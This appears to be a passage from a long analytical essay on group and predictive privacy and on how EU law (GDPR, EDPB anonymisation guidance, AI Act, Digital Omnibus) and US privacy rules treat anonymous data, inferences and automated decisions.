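The case is suggestive but mixed evidence for a group right. Many of the complaints concerned individual donors, who received the $700,000, and a settlement does not decide a point of law. But the board also separately agreed to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). It therefore dealt with the tribe as a group as well as with individual donors. NIH's *Arizona State University Case*, a set of teaching slides, concludes that broad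 consent may need extra limits for groups that find certain research topics sensitive.

### Groups that exist only inside an algorithm

The Havasupai had a shared history and a tribal government that could go to court. A model can create groups that have neither, such as people who shop after midnight, own an old phone and have recently moved house. The members don't know that the group exists, and they may leave it the next day if they buy a new phone or the company retrains the model.

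One objection to group privacy is that such a group has no voice or interests of its own. Defenders of group privacy can point to class actions, where a court can let one person sue on behalf of, for example, everyone who bought a car with the same faulty seat belt. The buyers have never met and were not a group until there was a reason to sue. A lack of voice does not rule out rights either, since babies have rights that other people must exercise for them.

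The comparison works only when the members want the same thing, as car owners all want a seat belt that holds. Of the 87 customers whom the shop flagged as likely to be ill, 30 are ill and 57 are not. If an insurer uses the flags to set premiums, the healthy customers would benefit from a more accurate model and the ill ones from a less accurate one, so no representative could speak for all 87 about how much data the insurer should collect.

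The 87 people might still agree that the insurer should tell them about the flag and let them challenge it. A representative could pursue that shared interest, and would need access to the insurer's system to find out who was affected. But each of them has that interest as an individual. Class actions therefore show how to protect people who don't know they have been grouped, but not that the group itself has privacy.

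### When a group's right works against its members

A group right can also restrict the group's members. If a tribal council could veto all research on schizophrenia, a member with schizophrenia might lose the chance of a better treatment. An algorithmic group has no elections, so whoever was most determined to speak for it could impose their views on everyone else. A group could also use a veto to stop researchers from studying how it treats women or minorities within it.

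A narrower right would avoid some of these problems. The group could have a say in what researchers publish about it by name, while each member remained free to join a study. It could also have a right to know how others use data about it and to object to that use, but not to forbid it.

This would work for a large study of schizophrenia that happened to include a few Havasupai patients and did not mention the tribe. It would not work if the illness had a genetic cause common only among the Havasupai, because the researchers could hardly explain the finding without identifying the tribe. Someone would then have to weigh the patient's interest against the community's, and calling one of them a right does not settle which should take priority.

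### Predictive privacy and prediction power

In *Predictive Privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) instead treats the wrong as one done to the individual, though with a collective cause. By Mühlhoff's definition, a company violates a person's predictive privacy when it uses many other people's data to predict personal information about that person without their knowledge or against their will. The company can do this without stealing data or undoing anonymisation.

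This definition helps with the earlier dispute about Mr S, the smoker whose insurer reads a study linking smoking to cancer. The scientists who published the study did not violate his predictive privacy, because they predicted nothing about him, but the insurer may violate it by applying the study to him.

Each person about whom a company makes predictions has their own claim to predictive privacy, so the algorithmic group does not need to speak collectively. Yet Mr S cannot protect his predictive privacy by refusing consent to the study, because the insurer relies on other people's data. *The Predictive Privacy Project* concludes that data protection "is not a private decision".

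Taken literally, the definition covers too much. A doctor who diagnoses an unconscious patient also predicts personal information from other people's data without the patient's knowledge, and nobody would want to forbid that diagnosis. An absolute right against such predictions is implausible. A more limited right could depend on who makes the prediction, what they do with it and whether it serves the person concerned. It would allow the doctor's diagnosis but forbid an insurer from secretly using shopping habits to raise premiums.

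Mühlhoff uses "prediction power" to mean the advantage that platform companies gain over the rest of society from being able to make such predictions. Prediction power concerns what a company can find out, whereas performative power, described earlier, measures how far it can change what people do. In the abstract of a talk hosted by TU Wien (2023), Mühlhoff argues that merely possessing a trained model is an enormous concentration of prediction power, and that trained models are the biggest blind spot in current data protection.

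"Merely possessing" goes slightly too far, because a model is of little use to someone who knows nothing about the people they want to judge. A researcher who never saw anyone's purchases could do no harm with the shop's illness model. But an insurer that already held purchase histories could buy the same model and score millions of people within hours. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and the volunteers could do nothing about it because their part ended when the training did. It therefore makes sense to pay attention to who holds a model before anyone misuses it.

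### Is the wrong just discrimination?

A sceptic could acknowledge all these harms and still see no need for new kinds of privacy. The police detain Ben, and the insurer overcharges each of the 57 healthy customers. Every victim is an individual treated unfairly, and laws against discrimination already deal with unfair treatment.

Those laws usually protect a list of traits, such as race, sex and religion. They would not help people charged more for shopping after midnight, unless that habit is a proxy for a listed trait. But lawmakers could extend the list or ban unfair treatment more generally, and neither change would require a theory of group privacy. American law on disparate impact is already based on comparing how a practice affects different groups, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. For most decisions about prices, loans and policing, the sceptic is probably right that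 fairness to individuals explains what went wrong.

Not every harm involves discrimination. If an acquaintance infers that Alice has HIV and treats her exactly as before, Alice has still lost control of her secret. A published claim about inbreeding among the Havasupai can hurt the community even if no employer or insurer acts on it. The shop that buys anonymous data charges all 100 customers the same price and infers nothing about any one of them, yet leaves them $2,235 worse off. Their complaint is that the shop used what they revealed together to take more money from them all, which is neither discrimination nor a loss of privacy in the usual sense.

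## European law: what the identifiability test covers and leaves out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data but not anonymous data. Organisations that use personal data must have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent or a contract, tell people what they are doing with it, and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. If a company analyses its customers' pooled data and then raises prices for all of them, they can complain under data protection law only if that data was personal.

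Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable ...". A person is identifiable if someone could identify them directly or indirectly, for instance from a name, a location, an online identifier or details of their economic or social identity. Under Recital 26, one of the introductory notes that guide the law's interpretation but are not binding, anyone judging whether a person is identifiable should consider every means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including singling the person out, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

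"Relating" has a wide meaning: the EDPB says information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The value of a house relates to its owner if the tax office uses it to work out the owner's taxes. A taxi's location relates to the driver if it shows when the driver takes a break, even if the company collected it only to plan better routes. Disputes about behavioural data therefore tend to concern whether anyone can identify the person.

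### The same file in different hands

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued his government because its websites stored visitors' internet addresses. Internet providers often give customers a new address each time they connect, so the government couldn't tell whose address it had without the provider's records. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such an address was personal data for the government if the government had a lawful and realistic way to get the visitor's name. German law appeared to provide one, because after a cyberattack a website's operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider.

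*EDPS v SRB* (2025) arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could link the codes back to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

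The Court held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal for everyone who has it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people who commented, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal for the agency. The agency still had to tell those people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when an organisation collects data, and the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them.

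An organisation can't avoid the GDPR just by sending its data elsewhere. In one of the EDPB's examples, a shop pays an agency to analyse its customer records. The agency must treat the records as personal data because it works on the shop's instructions and the shop can identify the customers. Coded hospital records may not be personal data for a research institute that receives them and decides for itself what to study, since only its own means of identifying patients count. But if the institute were likely to pass the records to someone who might be able to identify the patients, the records would be personal data for both the institute and the recipient.

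### Which attackers count

The people who might identify someone include neighbours, journalists, rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB warns organisations not to assume that they lack a motive. A contract that forbids re-identification is not equivalent to a legal ban, and even a legal ban helps only if the people concerned are likely to obey it.

The EDPB illustrates this with a media company that wants to share data with a local authority. Identifying anyone in the data would require the company's own records, which the authority could get only by breaking the law, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But the company's network security is becoming outdated, and hackers outside the EU could intercept the shared data and steal the records too, so the data is not anonymous for them. The company decides to improve its security and test the data again.

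Anonymous data can also become personal as technology improves. The EDPB expects AI, especially AI agents, to make re-identification faster and cheaper, so it will less often require the disproportionate effort that makes data anonymous. If identification becomes a realistic possibility, the data becomes personal again, and whoever holds it is responsible for how they use it. The EDPB recommends checking old datasets from time to time. This is sensible for data an organisation still controls, but the organisation can't recall copies it has already sold or put online.

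### Identifying someone without a name

The EDPB reads "identify" broadly, to mean telling people apart and being able to treat them differently. This greatly extends the law's reach over behavioural data, because companies rarely need a name to choose which advertisements, prices or posts to show someone. Under this reading, the law covers nameless profiles, such as a shop's record of Customer 7F3K, if the shop recognises that customer on each visit.

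The law's wording supports this reading, since Article 4(1) mentions online identifiers and Recital 26 mentions singling out. But the guidelines are still a draft, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the GDPR means.

Even the broad reading requires someone to distinguish one person from the rest. An advertiser that saw only the ID number of one of Google's interest groups could not have told the group's members apart. Similarly, a shop that charges everyone in a district the same price does not distinguish any of them from the others.

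### Three tests for a dataset

The EDPB proposes three criteria for checking whether a dataset is anonymous. The examples of failure in the table come from cases described earlier.

| Criterion | A dataset passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details in it is unique to one person | Only one customer bought both glucose test strips and a left-handed tin opener |
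| No linkage | Nobody can match its records to other data about the same people | Researchers matched Netflix records to public film ratings |
| No inference | Nobody can use it to learn something specific and meaningful about a person | Two salary totals reveal what the sixth engineer earns |

An organisation can safely treat a dataset as anonymous if it passes all three tests. Failing one doesn't by itself make the data personal, but the organisation must then check whether the failure could help someone identify a person. For instance, someone might link a medical table to another file by sex, year of birth and part of a postcode. When many people share those details, the link identifies someone only if the other file also contains a name or enough extra detail to single a person out.

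Long histories of purchases or movements will almost always fail the record isolation test, and they can fail the inference test too. In one EDPB example, an app company removes names from its users' location data and joins each user's locations into 24-hour tracks. One user spends every weeknight in the same residential building and every working day in the same office building, which reveals where that person lives and works.

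The linkage test is easier to pass when nobody has recorded the same facts elsewhere. The EDPB suggests that answers to an opinion survey might pass if they include no demographic details. Measurements of a patient's physical state might also pass if they vary over time and many patients have similar values.

The EDPB would treat a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so one successful identification can be enough to disqualify it. If some people remain identifiable and the organisation doesn't handle their records separately, the GDPR applies to the entire dataset. By this standard, the Australian medical file was personal data, since an outsider could match some of its records to people with certainty.

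However, the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. The EDPB describes a method that makes many guesses and correctly works out the salary of one employee in a large organisation. This doesn't count as identification because the attacker can't tell which guess is correct.

### With and without one person's record

The inference test has to separate what a dataset reveals about the people in it from what it reveals about people in general. The EDPB calls an inference specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, the inference must also be able to affect that person's rights or interests, and must depend on the dataset rather than on general knowledge or facts about the wider population. For example, "Green is a popular colour" remains anonymous even if someone concludes from it that Connor likes green.

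Footnote 43 of the draft shows how to tell the difference. The organisation produces the anonymised data twice, once from all the original records and once without those of one person, John Smith. If an inference about John Smith works equally well with both versions, it can't have come from his records.

Suppose a bank's old loan file contains 400 people who were under 25, self-employed and new to their address, and 120 of them (30%), including Marco, failed to repay. Without Marco's record, the figures would be 119 out of 399, or 29.8%, so the bank would make much the same prediction about him. But suppose the file also shows that a beekeeper in a small town stopped paying in 2019, and Marco is the town's only beekeeper. Someone who knows this can infer that Marco stopped paying, but only because his record is in the file.

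Differential privacy also compares results with and without one person's record, but it is much stricter, because its limit must hold for every possible database and every possible result. The footnote's method checks one inference from one dataset, so a dataset could pass for every inference the bank thought of and fail for one it had overlooked. The EDPB gives no figure for how large a difference must be to count, though another footnote indicates that it should be large enough for someone to act on.

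The method can also miss information that several people share. In the earlier example of ten housemates with the same infection, removing one person's record would still leave nine that reveal the infection. The EDPB partly addresses this by saying that "the population at large" means a large group, which rules out ten housemates, but it doesn't say how large the group must be.

### The loan file and the new applicant

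In Example 14 of the guidelines, mentioned earlier, a bank uses an anonymised file of other people's loans to judge a new applicant. The EDPB says the file could still pass the inference test, because the bank's conclusion about her comes from a general pattern and not from any record about her.

This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the guidelines. Information can relate to a person because of its purpose, and the EDPB says a dataset is clearly not anonymous if someone is using it to evaluate a specific individual. The bank is evaluating Sofia, and the file enables it to do so.

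According to the EDPB, the conclusion about Sofia is personal data but the file is not. This is reasonable. Otherwise, every statistic would become personal data as soon as somebody applied it to a person, and Sofia could demand access to a file about strangers or ask the bank to delete it. But the EDPB's position also means that nobody has GDPR rights over the file, because the people whose records went into it are no longer identifiable and the people the bank judges by it were never in it.

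The table follows the bank's model from start to finish.

| Stage | What the bank does | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Records who borrowed money and who repaid it | Yes |
| Anonymisation | Removes or blurs details until nobody can realistically identify the borrowers | Yes, because this is itself a use of personal data |
| Anonymous file | Keeps, shares or sells the file | No |
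| Training | Builds a model that predicts who will repay, then keeps or sells it | No, unless someone could extract borrowers' personal data from the model |
| Scoring | Enters Sofia's details and calculates her risk | Yes, because her details and her score both relate to her |
| Decisions about a place | Closes a branch or raises interest rates in a district with many unpaid loans | No, if the decision relies only on anonymous figures |
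| Decisions about everyone | Raises interest rates for all new customers | No, on the same condition |

The bank still needs a legal basis to anonymise the data, but it can usually rely on the one it already had if anonymising is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. It must tell borrowers that it will turn their data into anonymous data that the GDPR doesn't cover. The EDPB adds that prompt anonymisation can help an organisation justify what it did with the personal data beforehand, provided it also deletes the original data.

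These rules mainly protect the borrowers. A borrower might be happy to have her own record anonymised but dislike how the bank will treat applicants who resemble her. If the bank relies on its legitimate interests, Article 21 lets her object on grounds relating to her own situation, but those grounds do not easily cover a concern about strangers.

Recital 162 comes closest to linking the anonymous file to its later use. It says that an organisation processing personal data for statistical purposes should not use the results to support decisions about any particular person. A bank that relied on the GDPR's more lenient rules for statistics would therefore struggle to justify using the pattern against Sofia. But the recital isn't binding, and the bank could avoid the problem by anonymising the records under a different justification.

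In the last two rows, the bank will still use Sofia's personal data to open her account and charge her interest. The GDPR requires the bank to keep that data accurate and secure, but it doesn't govern whether the bank should have raised everyone's rates.

### Contesting an automated decision

Sofia's strongest protection comes at the scoring stage. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

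The Court of Justice closed one loophole in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but refused to reveal how it weighted her details. It argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

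The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This stops a credit agency and a lender from each claiming that the other is responsible. The ruling doesn't cover a company that trains a model on anonymous data and sells it to a bank, which runs it on the bank's own computers. That company never handles Sofia's details, so it has no duties towards her under the GDPR, even though its choices largely determine her score.

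*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation people can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. The Court ruled that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different details would have changed the result might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

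Sofia might therefore learn that the bank would have approved her loan if she had lived at her address for two years. This would help her correct a mistake or apply again later, but it would not show her whether the pattern was reliable or whether the old file contained too few people like her. Article 22 may not apply if a bank employee seriously considers her case before deciding. Many automated choices, such as which advertisement to show, usually affect a person too little for the article to cover them.

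### Rules that do not depend on identification

Other EU laws fill some of these gaps. The ePrivacy Directive, for example, generally requires websites to get consent before storing information on a person's phone or computer or reading what is already there, which is why they show cookie banners. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019) that this rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. The rule can stop a company from collecting even anonymous behavioural data on a website, but it doesn't regulate what the company learns from data it has lawfully collected.

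The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates systems by purpose and risk, and classifies those that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and check it for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. These duties apply whether or not the data is personal, so they cover the anonymous loan file and the training stage that the GDPR leaves out. Banks that use such a system must also assess which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them.

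The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. But according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a law in force since July has postponed deadlines in the Act, so Sofia may have to wait for some of this protection.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, credit, and pricing for life and health insurance, but not setting rents, pricing groceries or ranking ordinary social media feeds. The shop that raises the price of test strips across a whole region would have no duty under these rules to check its model for bias.

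The gap is clearest in policing. The Act bans systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't apply to software that scores squares on a map, because such software makes no prediction about a particular person. It also appears to fall outside the high-risk list, whose entries on policing describe assessments of people or groups, not places. The EU's data protection rules for the police are separate from the GDPR but define personal data in the same way, so they don't apply to a forecast that uses only anonymous crime counts.

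The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the data those systems learn from. This rule would require the developer to deal with the feedback loop described earlier if the forecasting software scored people, but apparently not if it scored streets.

The AI Act also bans some forms of steering. The ban protects groups as well as individuals, and it applies even if nobody is identifiable. A company may not use an AI system that deliberately manipulates or deceives people, or influences them subliminally, if the system seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. Most of the steering described earlier would probably not meet these conditions. A checkout page that hides the delivery charge may cost each customer only a few euros, and moving a search result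 down one place neither deceives anyone nor clearly harms them.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 2024, requires online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces to explain the main factors that determine what they recommend. It also bans them from designing their pages in ways that deceive or manipulate users, but this ban doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's law on unfair commercial practices.

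Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks that their systems create in areas such as elections, public health and users' mental well-being. These are risks to whole populations, so a platform can't dismiss them by showing that its data is anonymous. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. This could help outsiders measure a feed's effects, but it doesn't let them run experiments on the platform.

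Some of the Digital Services Act's most specific rules still depend on personal data, because they restrict profiling and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers only personal data. Platforms may not use profiling to choose advertisements for children, or base advertisements on profiles of sensitive traits such as religion or sexual orientation. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't use profiling, but a feed that showed everyone the same enraging posts would satisfy this rule. The Act also doesn't apply to a bank's loan model, a landlord's pricing software or a shop that sells only its own goods.

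Discrimination law can apply to decisions about places. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a district where most residents were Roma, but at about eye level elsewhere. It said people in the district had been tampering with meters. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained. The Court of Justice ruled that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because the company's treatment of the whole district affected her too.

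A lender or police force that treats a district badly on the basis of anonymous data might face a similar claim, but the claimant would have to connect that treatment to ethnicity or another protected trait. People who live in an area with many unpaid loans have no such protection if the area is ethnically mixed.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, reproduces the Commission's wording. Under this wording, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not realistically identify anyone from it, even if someone who might receive it later could.

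Much of the proposal follows *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same file can already be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The proposal's sentence about later recipients goes further than that judgment. The next table shows how the proposal would affect a file of customer records with codes in place of names.

| Who holds the coded file | Current law, as the EDPB reads it | Commission's proposal |
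|---|---|---|
| The shop that keeps the key | Personal | Personal |
| A buyer who can't identify anyone and won't pass the file on | Anonymous | Not personal |
| A buyer who can't identify anyone but is likely to pass it to a company that might | Personal | Not personal |
| A company that receives the file and can identify the customers | Personal | Personal |

Exempting a buyer who can't identify anyone makes some sense, since such a company can hardly answer people's requests about their data. But under the Commission's wording, a file could pass through several companies that had no duties under the GDPR. The law would apply only when the file reached a company that could identify the customers, and by then they would have lost control of their records.

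In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly opposed the change. They wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as the IAPP reported. They also objected to a plan to let the Commission decide, through later rules, when pseudonymised data stops being personal. This second objection is convincing because the plan would have let the Commission change the GDPR's scope without a new law.

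The member states dropped the new definition from their drafts early in 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), along with the removal of a plan to restructure Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the change, arguing that member states have moved most of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which gives businesses less certainty than a clear definition would and makes the EDPB more powerful.

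The June draft offered a compromise on pseudonymised data. A new Article 29a would confirm that pseudonymising data properly can make people unidentifiable to everyone except the organisation that holds the key. If someone else then passed the data to a third party who might be able to identify people, both the transfer and the third party's use would fall under the GDPR. This reverses the Commission's sentence about later recipients. The EDPB would also have to publish an opinion on which techniques work.

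Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation, according to White. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Among other things, Germany had wanted the position's likely effects assessed beforehand.

Although the agreed text keeps the definition, it would state that organisations may use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of their legitimate interests, without asking for consent. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the Austrian privacy campaign group, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would almost always override people's rights. KIberblick points out that developers already often rely on legitimate interests, although the legality of this has been disputed. The June draft still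 required developers to weigh their interests against people's rights, so noyb's description may be too sweeping. But a company that can train directly on personal data has less reason to anonymise it first.

The member states would also let websites measure their audiences without asking for consent, which would make it easier to collect the kind of data that companies turn into group averages. They rejected the Commission's idea of letting people refuse tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website.

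Another proposed change could make automated decisions harder to challenge. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. But people often want their data for other reasons. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki 2026, on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*). Turki's article covers a trade union institute's study, which predicts that the Omnibus will weaken employees' rights. The June draft focuses on whether the organisation can show that the person intended to abuse the right, which should protect most genuine requests.

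None of these changes would give anyone rights over the bank's anonymous loan file. The dispute about the definition concerns coded records that someone can still link to a person. A file that nobody can realistically link to a person is outside the GDPR under the current definition, and would remain outside it under the Commission's.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its position and expects to do so in February 2027. Its negotiators presented a first draft in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), but in early October the political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Members have proposed more than a thousand amendments to the GDPR and the cookie rules, and noyb found in its *Ranking* (2026) that some of them would again narrow the law's scope.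 Once it has a position, Parliament must agree a final text with the member states in talks that also involve the Commission, so the narrower definition could still return.

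## Rules in the United States, China and India

Nobody has rights over the bank's anonymous loan file under EU law. American state privacy laws would treat it much the same way, because they also stop applying once nobody can link the data to a person. Other rules depend on how a company uses data, how many people the data covers, or what harm it could do.

| Rule | What triggers it | Can it apply when nobody is identifiable? |
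|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act | A link between information and a person or household | No |
| Colorado's rule on sensitive inferences | A guess about someone's health, religion or similar trait | No |
| New York's pricing disclosure law | Use of a customer's own data to set a price | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deception, or serious harm to consumers | Yes |
| US rule on bulk sensitive data | The type and volume of data, and who receives it | Yes |
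| China's rules on important data | Possible harm to national security or the public | Yes |
| India's proposed community rights | A community's interest in data about it | Yes, but they never became law |

### Seeing an inference in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied since 2020 to businesses above a certain size, but not to public agencies or nonprofit organisations. It covers information that someone could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, to a particular consumer or household. Because households are included, a combined purchase figure for everyone at Anna Keller's address could be personal information even if it didn't show who bought what.

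The act excludes aggregate consumer information and deidentified data. Aggregate consumer information describes a group, and nobody can reasonably link it to a consumer, household or device. According to the definition reprinted by Vote Smart, a file of separate records with the names removed is not aggregate information. Such a file may count as deidentified if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The business must also take reasonable precautions, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and contractually bind anyone who receives the data.

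The words "infer information about" probably refer only to inferences about the people the records describe, because the rest of the definition is about connecting records to those people. On a literal reading, the shop's illness study would never be deidentified, because it lets the shop infer something about every new customer.

An inference about a particular consumer can itself be personal information. California's attorney general and a deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, concluded that people can generally demand to see what a business has inferred about them. The opinion, which does not bind courts, sets two conditions:

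1. The business drew the inference from a type of information listed in the act, such as purchases, location or online activity.
2. It used the inference to build a profile of the consumer, meaning to predict something significant about them.

A shop that labels Anna a likely diabetic has met the second condition, but a business that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes the code has not.

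Bonta and Lee point out that the act covers information collected "about" a consumer, not only from them, so the shop must disclose an inference even if it bought the underlying purchase data from a data broker. It must also disclose inferences drawn from public records, though it need not disclose the records themselves. A Californian who has never dealt with the shop can therefore ask for the label, and can ask the shop to correct it if it is wrong. This could help the 57 healthy customers flagged as ill by the model in the earlier example, if they knew which company to ask.

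The ordinary right to delete is narrower because it covers only information collected from the consumer, which may not include inferences. Since 2026, however, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website.

Businesses can keep trade secrets. According to the opinion, a company may have to reveal a secret formula's result for one person, but not the formula itself. If it refuses to disclose an inference because it is a trade secret, it must explain why the inference qualifies as one. Anna could therefore see that the shop considers her a likely diabetic without learning that the label is based on an anonymous study, or that two in three such labels are wrong.

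In 2024 the legislature added that personal information can be held in an AI system capable of outputting it. This would cover a model that memorised Anna's purchases, but not one that only learned that people who buy test strips often have diabetes.

### Asking permission first in Colorado

Colorado's privacy act gives extra protection to data "revealing" sensitive facts such as a person's religion, health or sexual orientation. The Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Amendments to CPA Rules* (2025) makes clear that data can reveal such a fact by inference. Under the state's rules, someone's location becomes sensitive if a company uses it to infer that they visited a mosque and are therefore Muslim.

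A company must get consent before it makes such an inference. According to Justia's *Code of Colorado Regulations*, it may proceed without consent only if the person is over 13 and the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, among other conditions. In that case, the company must also delete the data and the inference within 24 hours, share them with nobody, and use them for no other purpose.

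The difference between Colorado and California matters most for inferences that a company doesn't keep. Suppose the shop guesses at the checkout that Anna has diabetes, raises the price of her test strips and immediately deletes the guess. If she later asked a Californian shop what it had inferred about her, it might have nothing left to show her. A Colorado shop would have needed her consent before making the guess, because few customers would expect a shop to diagnose them to set a price.

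Colorado's rule also protects people who have never dealt with the company, but only if the company makes an inference about them individually. The shop could still learn from group totals that test strips sell well in a Denver district and raise the price there for everyone. It would not have inferred that any particular resident was ill, so neither state's law would give the residents a say.

Other states are moving in Colorado's direction. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware have amended their privacy laws, with new limits on, for example, sensitive inferences, precise location and sharing data with other companies. General privacy laws will take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont, where Anna lives, in 2028. She will not have similar rights under state law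 until then.

### The federal bill

A national law could replace all of these. The *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, is a Republican bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April. It would let people see, correct and delete their personal data, and refuse targeted advertising and the sale of their data.

The bill excludes deidentified data, which it defines as data that nobody can reasonably link to an identifiable person or that person's device. According to *The SECURE Data Act*, a summary by the trade group Coalition for Healthcare Communication, a company claiming this exemption would have to promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients of the data to the same promise. Pseudonymised data would still be personal, but largely exempt from people's main rights. Anna might therefore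 be unable to demand a copy of Customer 7F3K's record, although the shop could look up whose it was.

People could also refuse to let a company rely on profiling, but only for decisions to deny them healthcare, rented housing or a job. This right would not cover a bank's refusal of a loan because of a predicted risk. It also would not cover a landlord's offer of a flat at a higher rent, since the landlord would not have denied the person housing.

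The bill requires consent for data that "discloses" a person's ethnicity, religion, diagnosis or sexual orientation, but does not mention inferences. A court might decide that an accurate guess discloses the fact. Colorado's rule settles that question, but the bill overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which probably includes Colorado's. In *SECURE Data Act*, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect this to eliminate state consumer privacy laws and data broker registers. They add that only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the new law, so people could not sue under it.

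The proposed SECURE Data Act would limit data collection to what a company needs for the purposes it has disclosed. The privacy campaign group EPIC objects in *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* that this lets companies decide which purposes are allowed. The objection is strong for behavioural data, because a company that discloses "developing pricing models" as a purpose could justify collecting data on almost any purchase.

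The bill has little chance of passing this year. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan told Quinlan in September that the likelihood of a general privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

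The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a much older power that does not depend on a definition of personal data. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
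- They cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A small harm to many people can count as substantial. If the 200,000 extra purchases in the earlier checkout example came from hiding a $5 delivery charge until the last moment, those customers would pay $1 million in hidden charges. The FTC could act against the page without showing that the shop knew who any of them were.

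An openly displayed price would be much harder to challenge. If the shop used group data to add a dollar to the price of test strips throughout Vermont, Anna could see the new price and perhaps buy them elsewhere. The FTC would struggle to show that she had been deceived, or that she couldn't avoid the harm, unless other shops had raised their prices too.

The FTC has used the same power against companies that trade in location data. In December 2024 it brought a case against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. Immigration agencies had used Venntel's data to find people to arrest. Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones and other devices. The signals carried device codes instead of names. According to the FTC, the companies sold data that could show visits to clinics and places of worship, and kept using people's locations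 after learning that those people had not given informed consent. The FTC also accused Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion.

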